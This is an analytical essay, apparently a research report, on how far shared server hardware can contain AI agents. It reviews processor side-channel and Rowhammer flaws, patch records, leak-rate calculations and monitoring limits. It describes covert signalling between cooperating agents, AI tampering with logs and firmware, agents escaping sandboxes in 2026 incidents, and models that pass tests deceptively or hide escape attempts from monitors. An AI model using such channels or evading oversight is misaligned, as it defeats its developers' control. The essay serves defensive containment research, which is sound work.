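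In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues proposed a compromise for clouds that divides one server's cores among customers without a shared hypervisor controlling them. The design needs new hardware support.

Keeping guests on separate cores works on current processors. Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, reviewed the processor flaws disclosed since 2018 and found that more than 30 could not be exploited from one core to another. Only one, CrossTalk in 2020, leaked enough between cores for a processor maker to issue a security advisory. Designers put the fastest parts inside each core, so cores share relatively little.

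Separating guests from each other is not enough if the hypervisor still runs on their cores. In *Quarantine*, Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues (2023) moved nearly all of the hypervisor's work to other cores. By their count, this blocked 24 of the 27 known transient-execution attacks on Intel processors. It slowed a test of basic operating-system operations by 11.2% on average, whereas Linux's default defences made the same kind of test take almost twice as long on an older server chip. The design would probably have stopped L1TF Reloaded too, because that attack could read only data in the cache of the core it ran on.

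These counts cover attacks that steal from an unwilling victim. Two cooperating agents on different cores can still signal each other through a larger cache or the connection to memory, and Rowhammer still works if their data is on the same memory chips. Dedicated cores may also cost AI developers more than they cost cloud companies. Castes and Baumann point out that public clouds don't usually promise the same core to several virtual machines at once, but a developer running thousands of short jobs may want to do that.

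A server could also run untrusted code on cores that never speculate. Randal (2023), in *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware*, argues that such cores can perform as well as ordinary cores that have every relevant defence turned on. They would compare less well in practice because, according to Randal, cloud providers generally leave many of those defences off to save money. Cores without speculation would stop Spectre, but programs could still learn about each other through a shared cache.

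Disconnecting a sandbox from the network, as OpenAI did for training, limits where leaked data can go, but data can still leak through shared hardware. Every machine that shares hardware with the sandbox therefore has to be offline too.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues tried to remove timing channels while still letting programs take turns on the same hardware. Whenever a core switches between programs that should be separate, the operating system clears the core's own caches and predictors. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and that program could use the delay as a signal, so the operating system always waits as long as clearing could possibly take.

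Clearing the larger caches would be slow and would not help when several cores use them at once, so the operating system divides them by giving each program memory addresses that map to different parts. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel. When two programs shared one kernel, Ge and colleagues sent 395 bits per second between them through the kernel's use of the cache, enough to leak a 32-byte key in less than a second. With separate copies, the average leak per attempt fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006, which they considered negligible.

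Dividing the cache slowed most test programs by less than 2% on an Intel processor, and waiting at each switch added about 0.7%. A few programs ran faster because other programs could no longer push their data out of the cache.

These figures leave out the processing capacity lost when cores sit idle. Ge and colleagues could not stop programs on different cores from signalling through the memory connection, so to prevent covert channels they assumed that only one group of programs would run on the whole processor at a time. On a 64-core server, an agent that needed two cores would leave the other 62 idle during its turn.

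Existing processors also lack some of the necessary controls. On the Intel chip, a channel of about 0.05 bits per attempt remained in one cache, mostly because of the prefetcher, which loads data before a program needs it. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) describes an instruction, added to an open-source RISC-V processor, that clears all such hidden state inside the core with about 2% overhead. This instruction needed only 0.4% more silicon, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. A RISC-V working group is considering adding it to the standard instruction set.

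A proof that time protection works has to cope with chip details that manufacturers keep secret. Nobody outside the company can predict the exact order in which a processor will access memory. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* therefore considers every address that a program, or the kernel acting for it, might touch. If $T_d$ is that set for program $d$, and $P_d$ is the part of memory assigned to $d$, the proof must show that

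$$T_d \subseteq P_d$$

The order of accesses inside $P_d$ then doesn't matter, as long as the hardware keeps the partitions apart and clears everything else. Sison (2026) writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the proof relies entirely on a new contract specifying what hardware must do. A processor that broke the contract could still leak information, even if the kernel were correct.

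The proof is unfinished. The team had to rethink an early approach because it broke seL4's existing proofs in at least 685 places. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection* (September 2026) also described work on one-way communication, in which the receiver cannot signal back through timing. An AI sandbox could use this to receive documents or software packages safely. Copying the data between separate memory areas removed the leak but added about 19 to 34% overhead per page of memory, so the team is now testing hardware support.

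Even perfect time protection separates only the programs that someone has told the operating system to separate. Randal's *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) points out that such methods have no effect when the attacker and victim are on the same side of the boundary. If a developer put monitoring software inside an agent's virtual machine, these methods would not protect it from the agent.

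### Denying clocks and randomness

The online essay *Side-channels* proposes restricting what a contained program can observe. A deterministic program that runs correctly gives the same result for the same inputs, regardless of the time of day, the temperature of the chip or anything else happening nearby. The essay therefore proposes giving an AI no clock, network, randomness or other source of unpredictable information, and storing its data in error-correcting memory. The developer would also have to choose training data that revealed nothing unwanted about the world, because the AI could still learn from it.

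If this worked, the contained program could not steal secrets through Spectre or a shared cache, because it would have no way to measure time. Two agents in such sandboxes could not exchange covert messages either, since neither could detect the other's signals.

It does much less to stop information from getting out. A contained program could still signal the way Lampson described if the receiver has a clock. The essay accepts that people outside can also measure a computer's timing, sound and magnetic fields. The program's ordinary answers could influence whoever reads them.

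Commenters on the essay doubted that anyone could remove every source of unpredictability. Large AI systems run on many processors at once, and a task can use another task running in parallel as a makeshift clock if it can read the other's progress. Rounding errors can also reveal how a machine divided up a calculation. The author replied that software can coordinate parallel work so it always gives the same result, and that programs on blockchains already have to be deterministic.

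Hardware faults are a stronger objection. The author cited rates of 0.2 to 20 memory errors per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even the highest of these figures imply an average of 0.06 errors for the whole run. But this calculation assumes that faults are random, and Rowhammer lets a program cause errors deliberately, sometimes even in error-correcting memory. The pattern of these errors can also reveal nearby data.

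Ge and colleagues thought that preventing programs from telling the time was practical only in extremely constrained cases. One system they describe, StopWatch, runs three copies of a program and releases each result at the median of the copies' times, which makes the program much slower. Partial restrictions are also hard to maintain. Cloudflare restricted access to clocks, but its testers could still get timing information over the network.

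The method therefore suits an AI with a narrow task and fixed inputs, such as one learning to play Go against itself. A coding agent usually needs tools that read the clock, run tasks in parallel or download software. A developer could replace some of those tools with deterministic versions, but each tool that remained nondeterministic would weaken the guarantee.

### Confidential computing

Processor makers already sell hardware that isolates virtual machines, an approach called confidential computing. It encrypts a guest's memory and restricts what the hypervisor can do, so customers need not trust the cloud company running the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

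In January 2026 researchers published StackWarp, an attack on AMD's system. Theobald (2026), writing for the German research centre CISPA, reports in *StackWarp* that it affected every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 when simultaneous multithreading was on. The attack disturbed a shared unit that helps a core keep track of a program's working data. An attacker could use it to change what a program did inside a protected guest and take over the whole virtual machine without breaking the encryption. AMD released microcode patches.

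TDXRay, another paper, from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from guests protected by Intel's TDX. Intel's April response, *TDXRay* (2026), described this as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared parts such as caches. Intel said that software inside the guest could prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. TDX therefore does not promise to hide a program's pattern of memory use from the host. Before 2018, the industry also relied on software to prevent cache-timing leaks. That may be reasonable for a small encryption library, but rewriting every program in a virtual machine to hide its memory use is much harder.

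In both attacks the host targets the guest, whereas AI containment has to protect the host from the guest, so these results don't show that an AI agent could escape from a confidential virtual machine. But they are a warning that new isolation chips like Guillotine's can have flaws of their own. Anyone planning to rely on such chips needs to know which leaks the maker's security guarantee excludes.

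Confidential computing could make containment harder because it stops the host from inspecting the guest's memory, and Guillotine's designers want the hypervisor to be able to read everything a model stores. AI developers have better reason to use confidential computing when they run their own models on rented servers and want to keep the cloud company from copying the weights. Mickens and colleagues mention five security levels for protecting weights, the top two of which require confidential computing.

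## Disclosure, patches and real-world use compared

New isolation hardware takes years to reach data centres. In the meantime, operators depend on patches, which help only if they come out before attackers exploit the flaw and operators install them and leave them on.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Boundary broken | Reported | Public | First fix | Next known bypass | Cause removed in new chips? |
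|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Program to kernel | Mid-2017 | January 2018 | Page-table isolation | None for Meltdown itself | Yes |
| Spectre v2 | Program to kernel, guest to host | June 2017 | January 2018 | Retpoline | Retbleed, 2022 | No |
| L1TF | Guest to host and other guests | January 2018 | August 2018 | Cache clearing | L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | Yes |
| MDS | Programs or virtual machines on one core | March 2018 | May 2019 | Buffer clearing | TAA, November 2019 | Partly |
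| Downfall | Programs or virtual machines on one core | August 2022 | August 2023 | Microcode update | None known | Yes |
| VMScape | Guest to hypervisor | June 2025 | September 2025 | Predictor flush | None known | No |
| Interrupt injection | Program to kernel | February 2026 | August 2026 | Linux patch | None known | Unclear |
| Rowhammer in main memory | Any, by altering memory | Not known | 2014 | Target row refresh | TRRespass, 2020 | Not yet |
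| Rowhammer in graphics cards | Program to card, later to host | January 2025 | July 2025 | Error correction | GPUThor, August 2026 | Unclear |

Intel could remove Meltdown, L1TF and Downfall from later processors because each came from a specific design fault. Chip makers have only been able to limit Spectre and Rowhammer, because Spectre comes from speculative execution itself and Rowhammer comes from the physics of memory cells.

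Interrupt injection is harder to classify. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to Linux's implementation of Safe RET, which would make it a software bug. Trujillo and Yan see a weakness in the whole approach, and if they are right, patching one gap in Linux will not be enough.

"None known" also means less for a recent fix than for an old one. The fix for interrupt injection has been public for only a few months, whereas the L1TF defences lasted seven years before anyone publicly defeated them on a real cloud. Guidance can also go out of date. Intel revised its advice on branch history injection in April 2024, two years after the attack became public, because researchers had found more code in the Linux kernel that an attacker could use.

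Buying new chips doesn't always help. AMD said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks it disclosed in July 2025. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* reported that AMD had reversed that statement and added a third flaw, which the Xen project calls TSA-Fill.

Newer chip designers can also repeat old mistakes. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes attacks showing that processors from SiFive and T-Head are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. On one of them, researchers read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for Intel and ARM chips do not transfer directly, so these processors were released with an eight-year-old flaw and few of the defences against it.

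The cases also call for different responses once an operator learns of an attack. If a key has leaked, the operator can replace it, and frequent replacement helps against slow leaks. L1TF Reloaded needed more than 20 minutes to read a web server's key, so a key that changed every few minutes would have expired first. Meltdown, however, could copy a key in well under a second. After a successful Rowhammer attack, the operator has to rebuild the machine from a clean copy, because the attacker may have changed anything on it, including the tools that would reveal the change.

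### How many flaws are secret at once

Embargoes averaged between seven and eight months across the eight cases with known dates, but they varied widely. VMScape stayed secret for about three months after its discoverers reported it (in June 2025, according to SecurityWeek), while MDS stayed secret for more than 13 months.

The number of reported flaws that are still secret at any moment depends on how often reports arrive and how long each embargo lasts:

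$$\text{secret flaws} = \text{reports per year} \times \text{years each stays secret}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers report four flaws a year and each stays secret for six months. Then an average of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ flaws are known to somebody but unpublished at any moment. If the reports arrive independently, the chance that no reported flaw is secret on a given day is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Real reports tend to cluster, as they did in 2017 and 2018, so there are more days with no secret flaws and some days with many more than two.

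Four new flaws a year is a plausible rate for server processors. StackWarp, interrupt injection, Branch Target Reuse and TSA-Fill all became public in 2026. But TSA-Fill affects AMD's Zen 5 and interrupt injection affects AMD's older designs, so no single server had all four, and the average number under embargo for one machine would be lower. Longer embargoes raise the average. At four flaws a year, the same calculation gives 2.5 if embargoes last seven and a half months, as they did in the real cases.

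The flaw totals that chip makers publish can't be used to estimate this rate. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 flaws in the November 2026 advisories from Intel and AMD, some still without fixes. Many were ordinary bugs in graphics software and other code, and few would let one customer read another's memory.

For most operators, exposure continues after the embargo ends. When Google announced the Zen 5 flaws, it had already protected its virtual machines from each other and its hosts from the virtual machines. Customers still had to protect programs inside a virtual machine from one another. According to The Hacker News, they needed a patch from their operating system's supplier and then had to stop the virtual machine and start it again, because a reboot was not enough. Google did not explain how customers could tell when their machines were ready for this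 step.

The microcode had been available since 23 September, but by 12 November the Linux distribution Debian had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable test version. If patching adds two months to a six-month embargo, an operator is exposed to each flaw for eight months, and the average in the illustration rises from 2 to about 2.7.

There are also flaws that nobody has reported, probably many more than these. Moghimi estimated that Downfall had exposed users for at least nine years before its publication. If that were typical and reports kept arriving at four a year, the same formula would give about 36 undiscovered flaws in use at any moment. That figure is very rough because it is based on the age of one flaw. An attacker would also have to find these flaws, whereas several companies already have the details of an embargoed one on file.

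### What patches cost and who turns them off

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to about 50%. Much of the difference comes from how often a program triggers the defence. Researchers quoted by Openwall (2024), a security project, say that flushing the branch predictor can slow programs by up to 50%, so Linux rarely does it by default. It flushes mainly when switching to programs that run under a system-call filter or have enabled extra protection.

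The VMScape patch uses the same flush more sparingly and typically slows systems by about 1%, but Linux Journal reports a slowdown of 5% or more on servers that use disks and networks heavily. In *CVE-2025-40300*, Red Hat likewise expects the largest slowdown on servers that switch frequently between the hypervisor's user-space program and the guest.

An AI sandbox could be at either end of this range. An agent that spends hours on one calculation would rarely trigger the flush, but one that constantly reads files and installs software might trigger it often. A developer would therefore need to measure its own workload rather than rely on the average for ordinary cloud customers.

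Among the other defences, the worst performance losses are about 10% for those against Rowhammer, 30% for switching off multithreading and, by Intel's estimate, 50% for the Downfall update.

Newer processors can lose less speed to these defences. *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*, a 2023 encyclopedia article, cites tests by Phoronix in which AMD's Zen 4 processors ran slower with the defences off, presumably because AMD had designed them to run with the defences on. Old machines lose the most speed, so their owners have the most reason to turn the defences off, even though these machines also have the most flaws.

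The clearest public case of a supplier removing a defence came in 2025, when Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, switched off Spectre protections in the software that lets programs use Intel's graphics processors for general calculations. McKee's *intel-compute-runtime* notice (2025) extended the change to the long-term release that many servers run. Fudzilla reports that the proposal promised up to 20% more speed and assured users there were "no known exploits", and that Intel already distributed its own version without the protections.

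Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with Ubuntu's decision to disable the protections for graphics, because these attacks are difficult and attackers have easier methods. The title makes the change seem broader than it was, because Ubuntu kept the protections in its kernel. Canonical and Intel argued that the kernel protections made the graphics ones unnecessary.

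That argument is reasonable as long as the kernel's protections work. But it justifies removing a second layer of defence because the first exists, and the attack on Google's cloud succeeded by combining two weaknesses that engineers had judged harmless separately. The lack of known exploits is also weak evidence that the second layer is unnecessary, because attackers had no reason to write exploits that it would have blocked.

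Some individual owners also turn the protections off. A reader commenting on Schneier's post reported doing so on powerful home computers that never connect to the internet, and gaining up to 30% in performance. That choice is sensible for someone who runs only trusted programs, but it would be a bad one on a machine that runs an agent's code and holds anything the agent should not read, even if the machine is offline. Nobody has published a count of how many servers run with defences off, although Randal wrote in 2023 that cloud providers generally leave many of them off.

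Severity ratings give administrators another reason to delay patching, since a team that fixes the most severe flaws first will reach medium ones late. Intel (2018) rated Spectre v2 only 5.6, or medium, and Google rated the 2026 Zen 5 flaws medium as well. The ratings are this low partly because the attacks are difficult and the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Every user of a service whose purpose is to run untrusted programs meets that second condition, so the published rating understates the risk for such a service.

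Old chips also stay in service long after manufacturers have corrected their designs. Hertogh and colleagues note that cloud companies expect their hardware to last for years. This is why L1TF could still work on rented machines seven years after it became public. Even when a flaw has been removed from new chips, cloud customers may still be renting machines that have it.

### Evidence of real attacks

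People began experimenting with Meltdown and Spectre as soon as the details were public. Within a month, the testing company AV-Test had collected almost 140 files related to the flaws, and some reports treated them as malware. Grooten (2018) corrected those reports in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*. AV-Test believed that at least most of the files were demonstrations, the kind that researchers and curious people build from published code.

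No well-documented theft by a criminal group or a government using a transient-execution attack has become public since. On 12 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed none of the three Zen 5 flaws in its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Neither Google nor AMD reported any use of them. No real-world Rowhammer attack had been reported either by the time AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in 2026.

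### Why reported attacks are so rare

The usual explanation is that attackers have easier options. For this reason, Root (2025) thinks Spectre is unlikely ever to threaten home users (*Virtual-machine escape*). The 2026 escapes at OpenAI support this explanation, because they happened through ordinary software and its settings.

This explains less about clouds, where a customer can run any program but has no ordinary way to read other customers' data. Even there, a thief who wants a particular company's data may do better by stealing an employee's password than by trying to get a program onto the same server as that company.

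Difficulty clearly mattered in the past, because most of these attacks needed specialists and many worked only on particular processors and software. But most of the effort goes into the first working version of an attack. VUSec published its code for L1TF Reloaded, and engineers at Google and Amazon used it to reproduce the attack on their own clouds. Hertogh and colleagues note that attacks on similar flaws, including MDS, Downfall and AMD's scheduler flaws, use largely the same techniques, so a group that had mastered one would start the next with an advantage. Language models can already reproduce some published attacks for a few dollars. Difficulty is therefore a weaker reason to expect few attacks now than it was in 2018.

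Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. They cause none of the faults that ordinary monitoring is designed to detect, and months of permitted tests on two large clouds raised no alarm.

A rough calculation helps show how much we can infer from the lack of reported campaigns. If each secret campaign independently has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that all $n$ stay hidden is $0.95^n$. That is about 49% for 14 campaigns, so a lack of reports would be unsurprising, but less than 1% for 100. However, nobody knows the true chance of discovery, and if it were 0.5%, even 100 campaigns would more likely than not all stay hidden.

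Criminals are probably nearer the higher figure, because they usually have to sell what they steal or demand a ransom for it, and the victim then starts looking for the cause. Widespread criminal use is therefore unlikely. But a government that stole a few encryption keys could use them quietly for years, and it would be hard to rule that out from the public record.

For Rowhammer, the lack of reported attacks is somewhat better evidence that none have happened, because flipping bits tends to cause errors and crashes. On a graphics card with error correction, GPUThor stopped all work about once an hour. An operator would notice the problem, although many would blame a faulty memory chip and replace it without investigating further.

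## What the record implies for relying on containment

The history of hardware flaws supports an argument about AI containment:

1. Engineers trusted hardware boundaries that had flaws nobody had found.
2. Many patches for those flaws were partial.
3. A capable AI system may search for more flaws.
4. A developer therefore cannot treat containment on shared hardware as certain.

A particular sandbox may never fail, and even a flawed one is worth having. But few engineers would claim certainty for any security measure, so a developer mainly needs to know how much it could lose if a boundary fails and what would limit the loss.

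### Early arguments about confining AI

People were making similar arguments years before Meltdown. The philosopher David Chalmers had considered keeping a superintelligent AI in a sealed simulated world, but thought a perfect seal would be impossible, or at least pointless, since nobody could learn anything from that world. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up this problem and proposed a more secure way to confine such an AI, but claimed only that it "might delay" harm while people benefited from the system.

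One of Yampolskiy's ideas was to let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. This limits how fast information can leave, because an answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A four-option answer carries at most 2 bits, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 128 answers. But the limit holds only if the AI has no other way to send data. Ristenpart and colleagues built a channel in 2009 that carried 0.2 bits per second, and even one that slow could leak the equivalent of a four-option answer every ten seconds.

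Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, thought that limiting an AI to multiple-choice answers would be effective but would make it much less useful and harder to study. They looked for less restrictive ways to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, when its developers don't yet know what it can do or what its goals are.

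Several of the requirements that Babcock and colleagues set out concern hardware. Experiments running on the same machine must not be able to communicate through side channels, and an AI must not be able to leave information behind for a later test. Developers must also be able to restore the machine completely afterwards, so the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware. Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI could use Rowhammer to corrupt memory even if its developers had used a programming language designed to prevent such errors. They also warned that graphics cards share memory with the host but lack the protections that processors have. Ten years later, the GPUBreach attack took over a host from its graphics card.

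They were more hopeful about a solution. No existing mechanism was good enough alone, but they thought layers of them could go a considerable way towards solving the problem in practice. A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) published guidelines for building such sandboxes, which also had to withstand an AI's attempts to manipulate people.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that confinement is unlikely to work on powerful AI systems. It cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. A program could run another program and do harm only if that second program finishes. A method that could always predict the harm could therefore also predict whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

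However, the proof has little bearing on hardware isolation, because a developer who confines every program the same way doesn't have to predict which ones would do harm. The proofs about seL4 show that such confinement is possible for stored data. The case against relying on shared hardware has to come from the record of actual flaws.

### How well each step holds up

Trusted boundaries almost certainly had undiscovered flaws. Chip makers' statements about which flaws their processors have were sometimes wrong too. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* reports tests that found a leak on AMD processors, although AMD had published a paper stating that its processors did not have it. Intel had already documented the same leak. AMD decided not to fix it because it did not consider the leaked information sensitive. The researchers also found a leak between virtual machines whose cause they still did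 not know when they wrote the paper.

Past flaws don't prove that today's processors contain more. Researchers might be close to finding all of a limited number of flaws, and the steady discoveries in 2026 could just reflect better tools and more people looking. But chip makers keep adding features that could contain more flaws, and nobody has shown that there are fewer left to find.

The record is also much worse for some boundaries than others. Most known processor flaws leak data between programs that share a core, and very few leak it between cores. A developer who gives each agent its own cores therefore has better evidence of safety than one whose agents take turns on the same core.

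Not all patches were partial. Nobody has publicly defeated page-table isolation as a defence against Meltdown itself, and the L1TF defences lasted seven years. An uninstalled patch is often the greater danger. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that in the July incident, for example, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

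Green presents the post mainly as refereeing other people's arguments, but plainly criticizes how OpenAI responded to early warnings. Green adds that similar incidents have happened at other companies, and that the known ones may be only "the tip of the iceberg", since outside investigators keep finding more. The unpatched kernel strengthens the argument, because an AI system that can use a published flaw doesn't have to discover a new one.

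The claim that a capable AI may search for hardware flaws is the least certain step in the argument. Models have an excellent record of finding software flaws, but none is publicly known to have discovered a new processor flaw. Software flaws alone are reason enough to doubt that ordinary virtual machines can contain a capable AI, and Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that relying on one won't work.

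Many security professionals conclude from the 2026 incidents simply that AI companies neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely agree. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect it to need steady investment as agents improve. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

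Their view is a good guide to what developers should fix first, because an unpatched kernel or an exposed network service is a more urgent problem than a shared cache. But a developer that has fixed its software still has to decide how much to trust the hardware it runs on.

### What a slow leak can carry

Many engineers dismiss hardware attacks as impractical. For stealing a whole model, they are mostly right. VMScape read 32 bytes per second, and a large model's weights might take up a terabyte, or $10^{12}$ bytes:

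$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{32\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 990\ \text{years}$$

At its top speed of 12 bits per second, the attack on Cloudflare Workers could copy a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds once it had found the key.

| Data | At 12 bits per second (Cloudflare Workers) | At 32 bytes per second (VMScape) | At 17 kilobytes per second (Training Solo) |
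|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 21 seconds | 1 second | Almost instant |
| Page of text (3 kilobytes) | 33 minutes | 94 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Terabyte of weights | 21,000 years | 990 years | 1.9 years |

These figures assume the attack runs continuously at top speed, so real thefts would usually take longer. An attacker could save time by reading different parts of the weights from many machines at once, but at VMScape's speed, finishing in a year would take about 1,000 machines, each holding a copy. A developer can prevent this by keeping the weights off its sandbox machines.

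If a stolen key opens the storage system that holds the weights, the thief no longer needs the hardware leak and can copy a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit network connection in a little over two hours. The 990-year figure is therefore reassuring only if no key on the sandbox machine gives access to the weights. A developer can check this without knowing about undiscovered processor flaws.

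### Why finding the data takes longer than reading it

The total time for a theft is the time spent finding the data plus the time spent reading it:

$$T = T_{\text{find}} + \frac{\text{size}}{\text{rate}}$$

Searching for a small secret usually takes up most of an attack's time. SecurityWeek reports that VMScape took 1,092 seconds in total, and reading the key would have taken less than 1% of that. In 1,092 seconds, the attack could have read only about 35 kilobytes, a tiny part of any server's memory.

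The search in L1TF Reloaded was even larger. At one byte per second, reading all 800 gigabytes of the host's memory would have taken about 25,000 years. The team had to narrow the search drastically, and still needed about 15 hours on average to get the key from a busy host.

Defences that prolong an attacker's search for a secret can therefore help more than defences that slow down reading it. Replacing a key frequently is useful, but if each new key is stored in the same place, an attacker who has found that place can read it quickly. Starting a fresh virtual machine for each task is better because it usually makes the attacker search again.

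Two cooperating agents already have the data they want to send, so they only need to find a shared part of the hardware and agree on a code. They may also need to send very little. An agent can use one bit to tell another whether a test has started, and can send a 20-character message in about 13 seconds at 12 bits per second. Short signals like these, along with stolen keys, are a more realistic concern than the theft of a whole model.

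The claim that these attacks are impractical is therefore too broad. They still require skill, and success in a laboratory doesn't mean an agent could repeat them on an unfamiliar machine. But before 2025, people said the same about attacks on commercial clouds, and Hertogh and colleagues showed they were wrong about at least one.

### Whether monitoring would catch an attempt

Monitoring is most likely to work during the search. OpenAI's August rules allowed about an hour in total to raise an alert and decide whether to pause a run. A response that fast would have stopped a 15-hour attack if the monitor had noticed it early, but it would have been too late for an attack like VMScape, which took 18 minutes.

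Detecting an attack is harder. Hertogh and colleagues know of no way for a hypervisor to detect their attack reliably. After Cloudflare's detector missed the company's own test attack, Schwarzl and Pedersen began investigating whether the timing of a program's network traffic could reveal such attacks. That might help detect programs that use the network as a clock, but it wouldn't work for an offline sandbox.

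An AI developer can also read the agent's commands and often its written reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the agents in the 2026 incidents were still bad at hiding their traces. A developer can reasonably rely on that for now, but later agents may be better at hiding them.

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose one session in a million contains an attack, and a monitor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and probably one real one. Staff who investigate hundreds of harmless alerts may start to dismiss them, so a developer has to test how staff respond to alerts as well as how well the monitor detects attacks. Pausing flagged sessions automatically would avoid some of the delay of human review, but it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions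 for each real attack.

### What physical separation does not solve

Putting an agent on its own disconnected machine protects well against most of the attacks described so far. Choosing this precaution also means accepting the argument's conclusion, since the reason to stop sharing hardware is that shared hardware can leak. It is probably the best precaution available for a developer's most valuable secrets.

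Babcock and colleagues pointed out that disconnecting a computer does not protect the test data or the hardware itself. An AI that took control of its machine could alter the logs, and developers might then trust a false result. It could also change the firmware and affect the next test on that machine. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the logs and debugging information outside the AI's control.

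People also undo the separation. Developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem, and a machine that nobody can reach is hard to run. OpenAI kept some outside connections for this reason even after it moved training offline. In principle, an AI could also send signals by radio, because a computer's electronics emit radio waves that vary with its work. Shielding against this exists, but it is mainly military equipment.

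Finally, the AI's work has to leave the machine to be useful. If an agent writes a program in a disconnected sandbox and a developer runs it on an office laptop, the program has bypassed the sandbox without attacking it. Better processors cannot prevent this, so the developer needs to check the program and run it somewhere with limited access. Guillotine's designers expected that isolation might fail despite their special hardware, so they added physical ways to shut the system down.

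### When several layers fail together

Defence in depth is the usual response to a boundary that might fail. Babcock and colleagues wanted layers arranged so that an AI would have to break through the inner ones before reaching the outer ones. This would give detectors in the outer layers time to register the first break. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for separate reasons.

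For two layers, $A$ and $B$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\ \text{fails}) \times P(B\ \text{fails, given that}\ A\ \text{has failed})$$

Suppose each of two containment layers fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ of the time, or 0.25%. If every flaw that defeats one layer also defeats the other, they fail together 5% of the time, which is twenty times as often, and the second layer adds nothing.

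Real layers usually fall between these extremes. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a flaw that defeats both, that flaw alone causes a joint failure 0.5% of the time. Independent failures add about 0.2%, for a total of about 0.7%, almost three times the figure for fully independent layers. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 0.5%, whereas three independent layers would fail together about 0.01% of the time. The developer would then gain more by removing the common weakness than by adding a fourth layer.

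The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often sandbox layers fail. The arithmetic still shows why counting layers can mislead. A container inside gVisor inside a virtual machine gives several layers of protection against a kernel bug. But all the layers may run on one processor core, and a flaw like MDS could let an attacker read data across every one of them. Updates from a single chip maker can also fail together, as Intel's did in 2019.

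Amazon's defence against L1TF is a better example, because hiding guests' memory from the hypervisor still protected that memory when the cache defences failed. A developer can similarly keep important keys on a different machine from the sandbox. A processor flaw might then defeat every boundary on the sandbox machine without exposing those keys.

A developer who runs 1,000 identical sandboxes doesn't get independent layers either, because one flaw can make all of them vulnerable at once. Using different processors would limit the damage, but the developer would have to keep up with more kinds of patches, and an agent that could choose where to run would look for the weakest machine.

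### If the model does not try to escape

An aligned model, one whose aims match what its developers intend, would not attack its sandbox. Good training therefore reduces the risk of an attack, and it can be a separate layer of protection because a flaw in a processor doesn't change a model's aims.

But the risk also depends on how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic says this access made its developers more productive. If failures become ten times less likely but each does twenty times as much damage, the expected loss doubles.

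Developers also need containment to find out whether a model is aligned. As Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". An AI that knows it is being tested may want to pass even if it lacks the quality the test is meant to measure. A developer who relaxes containment because a model behaved well in tests is relying on those tests to be accurate.

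Alignment and monitoring can also fail together. A model trying to escape would have a reason to hide its attempts, so monitoring would work worst in the sessions where training had failed. Separation between machines would not depend on the model's aims in this way, although a more capable model might be better at getting past it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect additional work on control to reduce these risks more than the same amount of work on alignment. Their case is convincing for ordinary precautions, because companies knew about them but had failed to use them. It is less clear for hardware, because replacing shared processors with separate ones costs much more than installing a patch, and a developer with nothing valuable on its sandbox machines would gain little from separate processors.
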